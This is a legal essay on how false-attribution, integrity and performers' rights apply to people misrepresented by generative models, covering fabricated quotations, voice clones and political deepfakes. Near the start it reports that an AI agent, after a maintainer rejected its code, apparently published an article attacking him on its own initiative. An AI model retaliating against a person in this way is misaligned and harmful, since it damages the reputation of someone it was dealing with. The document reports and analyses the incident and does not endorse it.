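# Integrity and Attribution Rights for People Misrepresented by Generative Models

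## How generative models misrepresent people, and the rights at issue

Generative models produce new text, sound, images or video after training on very large collections of existing material. Because that material includes the words, voices and faces of real people, a model can produce a sentence that someone never said, or a performance they never gave, with their name or face on it. Several bodies of law are relevant to such outputs. Some protect authors and performers in what they make, some protect the commercial value of a name or voice, and some protect a person's image, words and reputation regardless of their commercial value. These laws developed separately and for other purposes, and they can lead to different results for the same output.

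In February 2026 the technology news site Ars Technica attributed invented quotations to Scott Shambaugh, an engineer who helps maintain matplotlib, a widely used Python charting library. Shambaugh had turned down a code contribution from an AI agent, a program that carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step, and the agent had then published an article attacking him. Ars Technica's article on the affair included quotations supposedly taken from his blog, among them a warning that a text about someone, even an inaccurate one, "can become part of a persistent public record". Shambaugh says in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he wrote none of them. The site withdrew the article, and its editor-in-chief, Ken Fisher, apologised on 15 February for "fabricated quotations generated by an AI tool", according to TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated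 Quotes*.

A Spanish case from the same year concerns the imitation of a person's face and voice. During the campaign for the general election of 29 November 2026, the conservative People's Party (PP) released a video with AI-made versions of several people connected with the governing Socialists. They included the former minister José Luis Ábalos, the former party member Leire Díez and Begoña Gómez, the wife of Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez, according to El Español's *La Junta Electoral desestima la denuncia del PSOE contra el PP* (2026). The synthetic Gómez says she has a university chair thanks to her husband, according to EITB's *Begoña Gómez lleva a tribunales el vídeo que el PP hizo* (2026). On 28 October Sánchez confirmed that Gómez had filed a complaint, according to Cruz Martín's *Sánchez confirma que Begoña Gómez ha denunciado al PP por el vídeo* (2026).

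Gómez lost, at least at this stage. *El juzgado inadmite la denuncia de Begoña Gómez contra el PP* (Barrionuevo, 2026) reported on 3 December that the judge had refused to admit her complaint, finding no sign of harassment and treating the video as political criticism within freedom of expression. The judge also pointed out that Gómez had continued to take part in the Socialist campaign (Rodríguez Corchado, 2026, *Revés judicial a Begoña Gómez*). Her continued campaigning is relevant to harassment, which depends on how the video affected her life, but much less relevant to whether a party may show her saying something she never said.

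Both cases are misrepresentations, meaning outputs that present a real, identifiable person as having said, written, done or performed something they did not. The Ars Technica article contained fabricated quotations, which are words presented as a named person's own that the person never said or wrote. The PP video used digital replicas, which are realistic synthetic versions of an identifiable person's voice or appearance. Such replicas are commonly called "deepfakes", probably after a Reddit user who swapped real people's faces into pornographic images in 2017.

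Rothman (2026) compares several legal definitions in *Reframing Deepfakes* and finds that they differ on whether an output must be deceptive, meaning that the audience falsely believes it is authentic or that the person approved it. Pennsylvania's criminal statute covers only a likeness that would probably deceive a reasonable person. Under Tennessee's ELVIS Act of 2024, the test is whether the person authorised the replica, regardless of whether anyone believed it. New York dropped the requirement of probable deception from its law on replicas of the dead in December 2025.

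### How a model comes to invent a quotation

A language model learns from a huge body of text how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is, given the text before it. To write, the software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text and repeats. Suppose a user asks what a well-known climate scientist thinks about nuclear power. Newspapers often print quotations followed by a scientist's name, so a quotation is a likely continuation, and one that fits the scientist's published views is likelier than one that contradicts them. No step in this procedure checks the quotation against a record of what the scientist said. If thousands of documents repeat a famous remark, the likeliest continuation may well be the real quotation. For a person's less famous opinions, the same procedure produces a fluent, plausible sentence that the person may never have said.

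Many chatbots can now search the web, which helps when the search works. Shambaugh's blog blocks AI programs from reading it. He guesses that someone at Ars Technica asked a chatbot to collect quotations from the blog or write the whole article, and that the chatbot generated plausible quotations when it could not open the page.

Giving a model a source does not guarantee accurate quotations either. CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026) reports that 15 of 53 posts in a newsletter by Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper *NRC*, contained AI-generated or otherwise fabricated quotations. Vandermeersch said that he had summarised reports with AI tools, trusted the summaries, and presented as quotations what he should have paraphrased. The CJR columnist, one of the people he misquoted, rejects this explanation because a search of podcasts and other sources found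 no similar remark that he could have been paraphrasing.

In *I wrote The Future of Truth and then found to my alarm*, Steven Rosenbaum (2026) says that 26 quotations in his book *The Future of Truth*, published in May 2026, did not hold up and that AI had "fixed" some of them as he revised. One was attributed to the journalist Kara Swisher, who never said it. Rosenbaum has an obvious interest in this version of events, but one detail fits well with how generative models favour likely wording, which tends to produce errors that read cleanly. Dead links and false reference numbers were easy to spot, while some of the errors that read cleanly survived five editorial rounds.

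### How a voice or a face is copied

Ginsburg and Austin (2025), in *Deepfakes in Domestic and International Perspective*, describe voice cloning as its defenders explain it. The model analyses recordings of a speaker for distinguishing features such as tone, pitch and manner of speaking, then predicts how that voice would say new words and generates the audio. The defenders refer to hours of recordings, but a system already trained on many other speakers needs far less, sometimes only a few seconds, so a voicemail greeting can be enough to clone someone's voice.

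Ginsburg and Austin add that some programs may instead rework the original recorded sounds. This distinction is important in American copyright law because copyright in a recording covers only the actual sounds on it, and the singer may not own that copyright anyway.

Video models work similarly. They learn from a large amount of footage how faces, bodies and light behave. A user then provides a few photographs or clips of a particular person and a written description of the scene. For a film star, the training footage may already contain enough that the user only has to type the name. Rothman mentions a short film of Tom Cruise and Brad Pitt fighting, which somebody made in February 2026 with the model Seedance 2.0.

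A single work can also combine a replica with false quotations. In September 2026 the Texas Senate candidate Ken Paxton released an advertisement in which a synthetic version of his opponent, James Talarico, delivers Talarico's own remarks. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, found that the advertisement combined remarks from different occasions, sometimes without their context, and altered some of the wording. A viewer who checked would find real sources for much of what the replica says, although Talarico never gave the performance shown.

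### Requested and unrequested misrepresentation

The People's Party wanted the video of Gómez saying that sentence, whereas the tool produced false quotations from Shambaugh that Ars Technica had not asked for. The person misrepresented may suffer much the same harm either way, but the law does not always treat the two cases alike. Some statutes depend on intent. Texas's election law, in Rothman's account, defines a deepfake video partly by an "intent to deceive", and a rule like that would not cover a quotation that nobody meant to invent. The difference also limits what an AI developer can do, because a model can refuse a request for a fake speech, but there is no such request to refuse when the user has asked an ordinary question.

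Some cases fall in between. Rosenbaum asked for help with his prose and, by his account, also received altered quotations. The agent that attacked Shambaugh is even harder to classify, because he could not establish whether its operator had told it to retaliate or it had written the attack on its own. He argues that this makes little difference, since either way one person with many agents could now do the same to thousands of people. That seems right as far as the victims are concerned, but who should answer for the attack depends greatly on whether the operator told the agent to retaliate.

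### Three families of rights

Moral rights belong to authors and, in a narrower form, to some performers. They let these people insist on being named and object to distortions of their work or performance that harm their honour or reputation. The rights are non-economic, and authors and performers keep them after someone else buys the copyright.

Publicity rights protect control over the use of a person's name, likeness or voice, mainly in commerce, and the income from licensing that use. They initially belong to that person, but in some American states others can buy or inherit them.

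Personality rights belong to everyone, famous or not. They protect image, voice, words and identity as parts of the person, whether or not these have a market value. Germany and other civil-law countries recognise them under that name, while English-speaking countries protect some of the same interests through defamation and privacy law.

Publicity and personality rights are not clearly separate. As Rothman notes, a Georgia court held as early as 1905 that a person's right over their own likeness was a matter of both liberty and property.

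The complaints over the PP video rely mostly on rights that protect the person. Leire Díez, whose replica claims to have hired thugs against a judge, accuses the party of calumny, digital impersonation and an attack on her moral integrity, according to Sanchez (2026), in *Leire Díez se querella contra el PP por el vídeo manipulado*. She wants the video taken down and argues that its false statements damage her honour, as The Objective reported in *Leire Díez se querella contra el PP por el vídeo con IA* (2026). In Spanish criminal law, "moral integrity" means a person's dignity and is unrelated to the integrity right, which protects an author's work or a performer's performance.

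### Six test cases

Rothman sorts replicas of real people by whether the person authorised the replica and whether the public takes it for an authentic recording. A person can be humiliated, or lose control of their own image, even when every viewer knows the scene is fake, and a replica the person approved can still mislead the public. Authorisation should mean consent to the particular use. In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, a case before a federal court in New York, two voice actors allege that a company recorded them for "research purposes only" and then offered clones of their voices to its customers.

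The six cases below are invented, and they vary these features along with profit, fame and whether the person is still alive.

1. A user asks a chatbot about a living economist. The answer includes a mild, plausible quotation under the economist's name that the economist never said or wrote. The user did not ask for an invention.
2. A video shows a living actor in a scene that she would have refused to play. It carries a clear label as AI-made, and viewers understand the label.
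3. An online service sells editing advice under a living novelist's name without asking him. A model writes the advice, and the advice is competent.
4. Someone clones the voice of a private person, makes the clone speak words that the person never spoke, and shares the recording. Nobody earns anything from it.
5. A politician approves a synthetic video of a speech that she never gave. Her campaign publishes it, and nobody tells viewers that it is synthetic.
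6. A singer has died. The heirs license the singer's voice to a record company, which releases a new song in that voice.

Most of these cases have real-life counterparts. The novelist's case resembles a class action by the journalist Julia Angwin against Grammarly, a maker of writing software. According to CJR, her complaint is that the company appropriated her name and those of dozens of other journalists to suggest to customers that the journalists were lending their editing skills to the product.

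Private people have appeared in political fakes. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026) examined a video of a man who claims to have been Talarico's student; the real Zyon Lewis says he is not the man in the video. A week later, an Associated Press report, which MPR News carried as *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), described videos that misuse real people's names and photographs against two Democratic Senate candidates. The cloned voice of a private person in the fourth case was not used for a campaign, so any objection to it cannot rest on harm to voters.

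In Walker's article on the Paxton advertisement, Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, observes that people who see a public figure do something bad may still feel badly about that figure even when they know the footage is synthetic. The same could be true of the labelled video of the actor.

Rothman remarks that the dead cannot authorise anything. Where the law lets rights in a person's identity survive death, an estate or company that owns those rights can give permission, and that permission may be legally valid even for a song that a dead singer never heard of.

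## False attribution: being named as the source of words one did not write

The right against false attribution is the moral right that most closely fits the problem of fabricated quotations. It lets a person object to being credited with something they did not make. An English judge enforced a very similar right for a poet more than 170 years before Parliament enacted its present form.

In July 1816 Lord Byron, then in Switzerland, read an advertisement for several poems under his name that he had not written. He sent it to his London publisher, John Murray, calling it "the most impudent imposition that ever issued from Grub Street", a name associated with London's hack writers. The letter is included in the Reading Experience Database. That November Murray went to court in Byron's name against James Johnston, who had advertised *Lord Byron's Pilgrimage to the Holy Land* and claimed to have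 bought the poems from Byron for 500 guineas. According to Dyer (2019), in *Publishers and Lawyers*, the Lord Chancellor, Lord Eldon, granted an injunction because Johnston would not swear that Byron was the author. Byron did not have to prove that he had not written the poems.

Dyer explains that Murray sued for his own reasons, to let the public know that he alone published the most popular poet of the age and to keep spurious poems from cutting into sales of the real ones. Eldon's court treated literary disputes as questions of property, but Byron had no property in poems he had never written, and the only thing of value Johnston had taken was Byron's name.

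Nineteenth-century law on falsely signed pictures was at first meant to protect buyers more than artists. In *R v Closs* (1857), the dealer Thomas Closs had sold a copy of a painting by John Linnell with "J Linnell" painted in the corner. The court quashed his forgery conviction because forgery had to involve a document or writing, and it regarded the signature as merely a mark on a picture. The Fine Art Copyright Act of 1862 then made it illegal to fraudulently put a false name on a picture or to sell a copy as the artist's own work. Commentary in the online archive Primary Sources on Copyright presents these clauses as protection against fraud. The Copyright Act 1956 gave people a claim over false attributions of authorship more generally, and the present British rule is section 84 of the *Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988*.

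### Who may claim, and over what

Section 84 gives the right to "a person", whereas the attribution right in section 77 of the same Act belongs to "the author of a copyright literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work". Someone who has never written anything can therefore use section 84 when a text appears under their name. Unlike an author relying on the attribution right, the claimant does not have to assert the right in writing beforehand.

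In *Moore v News of the World* (1972), decided under the 1956 Act, the singer Dorothy Squires won a claim for false attribution although she was not a writer. Her legal surname came from her marriage to the actor Roger Moore. The newspaper had published a first-person article about the marriage and presented it as Squires "talking to" one of its reporters. She said readers would wrongly believe she had written it. The jury awarded her £4,300 for libel and £100 for false attribution. The Court of Appeal held that the trial judge had been right to let the jury decide what impression the article gave, according to the case summary *Moore v News of the World*.

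The libel award was far larger, but it covered the damage that the article's content had done to her reputation. The £100 was for the separate wrong of presenting the words as hers. Someone falsely quoted as saying something harmless would have only the false attribution claim, and an award of that size would cover little of a lawyer's fee.

The false attribution must concern a literary, dramatic, musical or artistic work, or a film. For a film, the right protects a person against being named as its director. The Act defines a literary work as one that is written, spoken or sung, so an invented speech can qualify as well as an invented article. Section 84 omits the word "copyright", which suggests that the falsely attributed text need not be protected by copyright. This is relevant to machine-written text, which may have no human author. The attribution right excludes computer-generated works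 and articles written for newspapers, but section 84 does not.

British law gives performers a right to be named and a right to object to distortion of their performances, but section 84 protects only authors and directors from false attribution. A singer whose cloned voice performs a new song can complain under section 84 only if listeners would also take the singer to be the songwriter.

### What counts as an attribution

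An attribution under section 84 is a statement, "express or implied", about who the author is. An implied statement can outweigh an express one, as a court held in a 1998 case involving the *Evening Standard*, a London newspaper.

Alan Clark was a Conservative politician whose published diaries had sold well. From 27 March 1997 the *Standard* ran a weekly parody of them under the heading "Alan Clark's Secret Election Diary", later "Alan Clark's Secret Political Diary", next to a photograph of Clark. A short introduction below the heading named the real writer, Peter Bradshaw, in capitals and said he was imagining how Clark might have recorded events. Clark sued under section 84 and for passing off, the common-law wrong of presenting one's own goods as someone else's.

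The case depended on what readers would believe about who wrote the column. *Law report* (O'Hanlon, 1998) gives the reasoning of the judge, Mr Justice Lightman. He considered evidence from sensible people whom the column had deceived, and evidence of how much attention readers of the *Standard* paid to its contents, particularly to introductions like the one naming Bradshaw. He said he would have reached the same conclusion without the deceived witnesses. The column gave conflicting messages about who wrote it, and the small print beneath the heading was too weak to correct the impression the heading created by trading on Clark's fame.

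The Independent's *In the courts* reports that the defendant newspaper argued, unsuccessfully, that only a small minority of readers could be misled. According to the article, Lightman held that it was no defence that readers would have understood if they had been "more literate, careful, perspicacious, wary or prudent".

The two claims had different tests, however. According to the case summary *Alan Kenneth McKenzie Clark v Associated Newspapers Ltd*, passing off required only that one reasonable reading of the column would mislead a substantial number of people, while section 84 required the judge to settle on a single meaning. If a third of readers believe a column is genuine and the rest recognise it as a parody, that third may well be enough for passing off. Under section 84 the court must choose between the two readings, and it could reasonably choose the majority's.

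Clark won on both claims. The judge barred the newspaper from continuing the column in its existing form, but stressed that it could keep publishing parodies if it made Bradshaw's authorship clear enough. The newspaper's editor, Max Hastings, promised a special edition of the column called "Not Alan Clark's Diary", with Clark's eyes blacked out in the photograph. The Independent put the newspaper's legal bill at about £250,000, with damages still to come.

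### Knowledge, harm and duration

Whether a publisher's knowledge matters depends on how the text reaches the public. A person who issues copies with a false attribution infringes the right even if they believed the attribution. A person who performs the work in public or communicates it to the public, which includes putting it online, infringes only if they knew or had reason to believe that the attribution was false. An innocent publisher can therefore be liable for a false byline in a printed book but not for the same byline on a web page. The right also covers advertisements that carry the false attribution, so it would probably cover Johnston's notices today as well as his poems.

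Section 84 also applies to artistic works that someone has altered since the artist parted with them, if a dealer knowingly sells them as unaltered. Primary Sources on Copyright gives an example from the debates of 1862. Charles Landseer had painted a picture with two dogs in it, which his more famous brother Edwin had touched up. A dealer cut out the dogs and sold them as Edwin's work, had an inferior artist paint two new dogs in their place, and sold the rest as a Charles Landseer.

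A claimant under section 84 does not have to prove harm, so the section also protects people whose names have no market value. Harm still affects how much money a court awards. For passing off, Clark had to show actual or likely damage, and he could do so because he had an established reputation as a diarist whose name sold books.

The right under section 84 lasts for 20 years after the person's death, whereas the author's other main moral rights last as long as copyright, generally 70 years after death. During those 20 years, the person's representatives can enforce the right against new writing under the dead person's name. The holder can waive the right in writing, according to Chambers' *Art and Cultural Property Law 2026*.

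### An author's right or anyone's

Section 84 is grouped with the moral rights of authors, though the reason is not obvious. The attribution and integrity rights protect the connection between an author and a work, whereas a person who complains of false attribution is complaining that no such connection exists. The Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty, obliges its members to enact the attribution and integrity rights, according to Art Monthly's *Artlaw Retrospective*. It does not list a right against false attribution alongside them.

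Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on false attribution in 1989, in a dispute over forged watercolours that bore the signature of the Expressionist painter Emil Nolde. Nolde had died in 1956, and the foundation that looks after his legacy wanted the signatures removed. The court held that copyright law did not apply, because an author's rights concern the author's own works and Nolde had not painted the watercolours. It decided for the foundation under the general right of personality, which in German law can outlive the person. It considered that a painter of Nolde's standing still deserved this protection more than 30 years after his death. Under the British rule, the right would have ended in 1976.

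There is, however, a decent argument that false attribution injures the genuine works, which would make copyright a sensible place for the remedy. A forgery can damage an artist's body of work as well as the artist, because buyers become wary of real Noldes and critics may judge Nolde by pictures he never painted. Murray had a similar worry about the spurious Byron poems.

That argument cannot explain *Moore*, because Squires won even though she had no body of writing for a false article to damage. The German analysis fits her case better, and so does the wording of section 84, which protects any person. The British rule's only remaining tie to authorship is its requirement of a "work", which causes most of the difficulty when the false attribution is a short quotation.

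### The narrower American rules

American federal law has no general counterpart to section 84. The Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 (17 U.S.C. 106A) lets visual artists prevent the use of their names on works of visual art they did not create. It covers only paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and photographs made for exhibition, in single copies or signed and numbered editions of no more than 200. Nolde could have used such a law during his lifetime, but Byron could not have, because it does not cover poems.

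Writers used to rely on the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which prohibits false statements about the origin of goods. In 1992 Stephen King sued under it over *The Lawnmower Man*, a film that had very little to do with his short story of that name. A federal appeals court upheld an order barring the film's producers from calling it "Stephen King's The Lawnmower Man", but allowed them to say it was "based upon" his story.

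The Supreme Court narrowed this route in *Dastar v Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). After Fox's copyright in a television series about the Second World War had lapsed, Dastar copied the series, edited it and sold it on videotape as its own product, without crediting the original makers. The Court held that the "origin" of goods means the producer of the physical goods, here the tapes, not the author of their content. Dastar had made the tapes, so it had not misrepresented their origin. The Court also cited the 1990 Act to show that Congress writes specific rules when it wants authors to have a right to credit.

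*Dastar* was about a missing credit, not a false one. The Lanham Act also forbids misleading the public about whether a person sponsored or approved a product, and a living author whose name is on someone else's book can still try to argue that it does so. But some lower courts have read *Dastar* to exclude most authorship disputes from the Act. The claim must also concern goods or services in commerce, which leaves out a false quotation in ordinary conversation or in a news report.

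In August 2023 the American writer Jane Friedman, who advises authors on publishing, found several books on Amazon under her name that she had not written and believed were AI-generated. When she asked Amazon to remove them, the company asked whether she had registered her name as a trademark, which she had not. Amazon took the books down after her complaint attracted publicity. In Britain she would have had a straightforward claim under section 84 against whoever issued the books, because each was plainly a literary work with her name on the cover. She would not have needed a trademark or evidence of lost sales.

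### Applying the elements to AI text

Section 84 readily covers a whole book published under a false name, but it requires a "work", and a fabricated quotation is often a single sentence. English judges have refused to treat very short texts as literary works, including the invented word "Exxon" in a case of the early 1980s. They have been more willing to protect short texts since 2009, when the European Union's Court of Justice accepted that an extract of eleven words could be protected if it expressed its author's own intellectual creation. A striking sentence might therefore qualify, but one such as "interest rates will probably stay high for some time" almost certainly would not, because nothing in it is individual.

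Section 84 protects people less well against bland invented quotations than against eloquent ones. Language models favour likely wording, so the quotations they invent tend to be bland, and bland ones are the easiest to believe. A claimant's position improves when false words are mixed with real ones. In *Noah v Shuba* (1991), a magazine quoted from a doctor's guide to hygienic skin piercing and included words he had not written, and the High Court upheld his claim of false attribution. A chatbot that adds a sentence or two to a genuine passage creates the same kind of mixture.

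Section 84 probably does not apply to a citation that lists real researchers as authors of a paper that does not exist. Colleagues may think that the researchers published the paper, but the citation attributes only a title to them, not any text. In *Mata v Avianca*, a New York case of 2023, lawyers had relied on ChatGPT for precedents, and when the court asked for copies they submitted the text of invented judicial opinions that named real judges. Judge Kevin Castel fined the lawyers and noted the possible harm to the reputations of judges falsely named as authors. Because those opinions included text, in Britain they would come much closer to being falsely attributed works than such a citation would.

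A chatbot's answer that puts a sentence in quotation marks and adds "as the economist wrote" expressly attributes that sentence to the economist. The software's lack of intention does not change what the reader understands. It is less clear whether one answer to one user is a communication "to the public". A user who copies the answer into a blog post does communicate it to the public, and may become liable in their own right.

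Other products use a person's name without quite attributing authorship. Julia Angwin's class action against Grammarly concerns its "Expert Review" feature. Users could know that software had written the advice and still believe that Angwin had agreed to take part. That would be a false belief about her approval, and section 84 covers only false beliefs about authorship. If users thought the comments were her own words, the case would be much more like *Clark*. The American claim does not depend on which of these users believed, because appropriating a name can be wrongful whoever the public thinks wrote the text.

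The knowledge requirement matters most for the companies that run chatbots, since their chatbots' answers appear online. These companies know that their models sometimes invent quotations, and several studies have measured how often. In February 2025 the BBC published a test in which its journalists checked how four assistants (ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity) answered 100 questions about the news. Of the quotations that the assistants took from BBC articles, 13% had altered wording or did not appear in the article. A larger study by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union followed in October 2025. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed about 3,000 answers and found serious sourcing problems in 31% of them. That figure also includes missing and misleading references, so it is not a measure of how often assistants invent quotations.

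Walters and Wilder (2023) checked 636 references that ChatGPT had supplied for short literature reviews and found that 55% of those from GPT-3.5 were fabricated, compared with 18% from GPT-4. Companies have since replaced all the models in these studies, and the rates for today's assistants are probably lower. The Ars Technica and Rosenbaum cases show that invented quotations still appeared in print and online in 2026.

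Even the BBC's figure would not give a company reason to believe that any particular quotation was false. If about one quotation in eight is wrong, most are right, and section 84 requires that the company know, or have reason to believe, that the specific attribution is false. But if the person quoted writes to the company and identifies the false sentence, and the chatbot keeps attributing it to that person, the company can no longer easily say that it had no reason to know.

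## Integrity: distortion of works and performances

Unlike the right against false attribution, the integrity right applies when the person made the work and someone else has altered it or used it in a way that harms them. The leading cases concern sculpture, recorded music and television comedy. Since 2024, singers in India have tried to use the performers' version of the right against clones of their voices.

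### The clauses of Article 6bis

The minimum standard is Article 6bis of the Berne Convention. Under its first paragraph, in WIPO's *Berne Convention for the Protection of Literary and Artistic Works* (1979), an author can object to "any distortion, mutilation or other modification" of a work, and to "other derogatory action in relation to" it, where this would harm the author's honour or reputation. (WIPO is the World Intellectual Property Organization, the United Nations agency that administers the treaty.)

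Distortion, mutilation and modification all change the work itself. The treaty once covered only these changes, as the wording printed in the *Year book of motion pictures* (1930) shows. At a conference in Brussels in 1948, the French delegation wanted authors to be able to oppose every act prejudicial to the integrity of their work, and it largely succeeded, according to a report in the National Library of New Zealand. The library's copy of the 1948 text adds "any other action in relation to the said work", which a later revision changed to "other derogatory action". An author can therefore object to a use that leaves the work intact, such as a gallery hanging a painting in a degrading display.

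The act must concern "the said work", meaning a particular work that the author made. Works can be spoken. The treaty includes lectures, addresses and sermons, but it lets countries exclude political speeches and does not protect news of the day.

The act must also be prejudicial to honour or reputation. The English text leaves a little room to argue that distortion and mutilation are wrongful even without such prejudice. The French text, the *Convention de Berne pour la protection des œuvres littéraires et artistiques* (1979), uses a plural word for "prejudicial", so the requirement applies to every act listed, and the French version prevails where the languages differ. Reputation is what other people think of the author, while honour is harder to define and may include the author's own sense of dignity.

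After the author's death, the right must generally last at least as long as the economic rights, and each country decides who may then exercise it. The treaty also leaves remedies to national law, which explains much of the variation between countries.

### Whose view of the harm counts

Courts have disagreed about how to judge harm. Some have used a subjective test, under which the author's own view is enough, or nearly enough. Others have used an objective test, under which the author needs evidence that the change would damage their reputation.

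The Canadian case *Snow v Eaton Centre* (1982) is fairly close to the subjective end. Michael Snow had made a sculpture of sixty flying geese for a Toronto shopping centre, which tied ribbons round their necks for Christmas. Snow compared this to hanging earrings on the Venus de Milo, and other respected artists shared his opinion. The judge ordered the centre to remove the ribbons, holding that harm to honour or reputation could depend partly on the artist's own judgement, as long as the artist had reached it reasonably.

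English judges have required more proof. In *Confetti Records v Warner Music* (2003), the composer of a dance track objected to a version with a rap over it, which he said referred to violence and drugs. The judge had trouble working out what the words meant. He found no evidence of the composer's reputation or of any damage to it, and rejected the claim. French law gives authors the broadest protection, because its statute gives them a right to respect for their work without mentioning honour or reputation.

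The choice of test matters for synthetic media because the audience may know that an output is synthetic. Suppose a model rewrites a poet's elegy as an advertising jingle, and the jingle is clearly labelled as the model's rewrite. The poet is appalled, but readers think no less of the poet. Leaving aside any parody defence, the poet would probably win in France, might win in Canada and would probably lose in England.

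### Distortion by editing: Monty Python

American copyright law did not recognise moral rights when the British comedy group Monty Python sued the television network ABC in 1975. ABC had acquired programmes that the group had written and performed for the BBC, and that October it broadcast three of them as a 90-minute special. The special omitted 24 minutes of the original material, partly to make room for advertisements and partly because ABC considered some of it offensive. The group saw a recording in late November and sued shortly before a second special aired on 26 December.

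In *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies, Inc.* (1976), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, described how ABC's cuts changed Monty Python's sketches. In one sketch, a father recites words with sexual overtones until his wife pours a bucket of water over him. The edited version left this out, so he was dry one moment and soaked the next. Other cuts removed the climax of a sketch. The judges watched both versions and concluded that ABC had presented "a mere caricature of their talents" as the group's own work.

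The court ordered a preliminary injunction on two grounds. ABC had probably infringed the copyright in the scripts, because the group's contract did not let the BBC alter a programme after recording it, so the BBC could not give ABC permission to do so. The broadcast also probably violated the Lanham Act, since a credit can be literally true and still give a false impression of a product's origin. This reasoning treats distortion as close to false attribution, because viewers judge the group by a programme it did not make. The same would be true if a model rewrote a third of an essay and left the author's byline on it.

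Judge Gurfein agreed with the result but thought a notice disclaiming the group's approval would satisfy the Lanham Act, which in his view did not protect artistic integrity. The majority doubted that a few words could undo the impression left by a broadcast. Viewers who tuned in late would miss the notice, and nobody watching could compare the cut version with the original.

*Gilliam* is weaker authority than its fame suggests. It was a preliminary ruling, and copyright and contract could have supported it without the Lanham Act. When the United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989, Congress relied on Lanham Act claims like this one as part of an American equivalent of moral rights. The Supreme Court's 2003 decision in *Dastar* has since cast doubt on the Lanham Act ground.

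### Distortion by context: Jean Ferrat

*Deepfakes and Private Rights in the Perspective of EU Law* (Benabou, 2026) recounts that the French singer Jean Ferrat, whose father had died at Auschwitz, objected to the use of one of his songs on a compilation alongside pro-Nazi songs. Nobody had altered the recording. In February 2006 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil cases, ruled in Ferrat's favour. It held that a compilation with other performers' work could alter the meaning of a performance, so the company that had acquired the rights needed the artist's special permission.

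This ruling could be useful against synthetic media, for instance when somebody plays a genuine, unaltered recording under a generated video of an extremist rally. Benabou argues that an artist could invoke the moral right whenever a deepfake alters the meaning of a work or performance, even if the copy is accurate and the owner of the economic rights has agreed. The EU's Court of Justice came close to this idea in *Deckmyn*, a 2014 parody case, when it accepted that copyright holders may legitimately want to keep a work from being associated with a discriminatory message.

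Other countries might not follow the French court. British law protects authors against derogatory "treatment" of a work, which it defines as an addition, deletion, alteration or adaptation. Putting an accurate copy of a work on an offensive compilation probably involves none of these.

### When there is no work to distort

Monty Python and Ferrat could both point to something they had made, but many people whom generative models misrepresent cannot. For example, the quotations that Ars Technica attributed to Scott Shambaugh were new sentences, and his blog posts stayed online unchanged.

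One could reply that a fake harms the genuine works, as forged watercolours may harm Emil Nolde's own. A false quotation would then be a "derogatory action in relation to" everything its supposed author has written. This reading is hard to square with the treaty's wording, because "the said work" refers to a specific work.

Another reply relies on the training data. Benabou observes that a system able to imitate an author's style has probably copied the author's works at some stage, whereas a human forger could work from memory. She adds that a claimant must ordinarily identify the specific work reproduced. Even a claimant who can do so has shown only copying, not distortion. Copies in a training set may infringe the author's economic rights, but the works in them are intact and the public does not read them there.

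The integrity right is more useful when a model alters a real text. The BBC found both altered and wholly invented quotations in chatbots' answers, and only the altered ones modify something a person really wrote or said. Even an altered quotation infringes the right only if it harms the person's honour or reputation, which a slightly tidied sentence seldom does.

Ken Paxton's advertisement about James Talarico also started from real remarks, which could count as works if they were long and individual enough. But the treaty lets countries exclude political speeches, which could defeat the claim.

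### The performers' treaties

The Berne Convention protects authors, so singers and actors need other treaties. The WIPO Performances and Phonograms Treaty (1996) covers live sound performances and performances on sound recordings, and the Beijing Treaty on Audiovisual Performances (2012) covers film and video. Article 5 of each treaty gives performers the right to claim to be identified as the performers and to object to any "distortion, mutilation or other modification" of their performances that would harm their reputation.

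Both treaties are narrower than Article 6bis. They protect reputation but not honour, and they leave out "other derogatory action", so neither would have obliged France to decide for Ferrat. They also give performers no right to disown a performance that is not theirs.

The countries that negotiated the Beijing Treaty limited the right further in an agreed statement. Editing, compression, dubbing and formatting in the normal course of an authorised use do not in themselves count as modifications, and neither does the mere use of new technology. The change must also be "objectively prejudicial to the performer's reputation in a substantial way", so the treaty's test is objective. An actor who has agreed to a film would therefore find it hard to object merely because the distributor used a voice model to dub it into Spanish. She would have a better case if the dubbing made her acting ridiculous.

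### Does a replica use a performance?

Mathilde Pavis, in *“Deepfakes”, “digital replicas” and performers’ rights*, describes performers' rights as both the best and the worst framework for protecting performers in the age of AI. They have a long international history and include both economic and moral rights. But they apply to recordings, and an imitation, digital or otherwise, does not copy a recording. Digital replicas are therefore not covered, and she wants legislators to extend the rights to them expressly. She adds that moral rights help only where they are broad and the performer cannot waive them.

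*Demystifying Performers' Rights in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Jansen, 2026), a study of South African law, interprets the existing rights in much the same way and explains how they came to be so limited. When audiences had to buy a ticket to hear a singer, contracts gave performers enough protection. The phonograph and the cinema let others exploit a performance without the performer being there, and lawmakers created performers' rights to control that. Mimicking a singer did not infringe these rights.

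Benabou thinks the existing rights could be enough if courts interpreted "performance" broadly. She gives the example of a fake Janis Joplin song. Joplin never sang it, but a developer could not make it without copying songs she did sing, because recordings of her speaking in interviews would not do. The replica is commercially attractive because it extracts the value of all her earlier performances.

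The disagreement is partly about whether to look at training or output. Pavis's objection concerns mainly the output, while Benabou relies on the copying that made it possible. Both can be right about the same system, because a developer may copy hundreds of recordings in training and then release a song that contains none of them. Jansen treats the stages separately. She considers it fairly straightforward that copying a recording for training may infringe the performer's reproduction right. Whether the output contains a "substantial part" of any recording depends on the system, and a substantial part is easier to show in a simple face swap than in a wholly new performance.

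A European decision that Benabou cites poses a problem for her argument. In *Pelham* (2019), the Court of Justice held that a record producer cannot object to a sample that is unrecognisable to the ear in the new recording. People who hear a cloned voice recognise the singer but do not hear a sample of any particular recording. The decision concerned producers' rights, so a court might treat performers differently, though the case for doing so would be hard to make.

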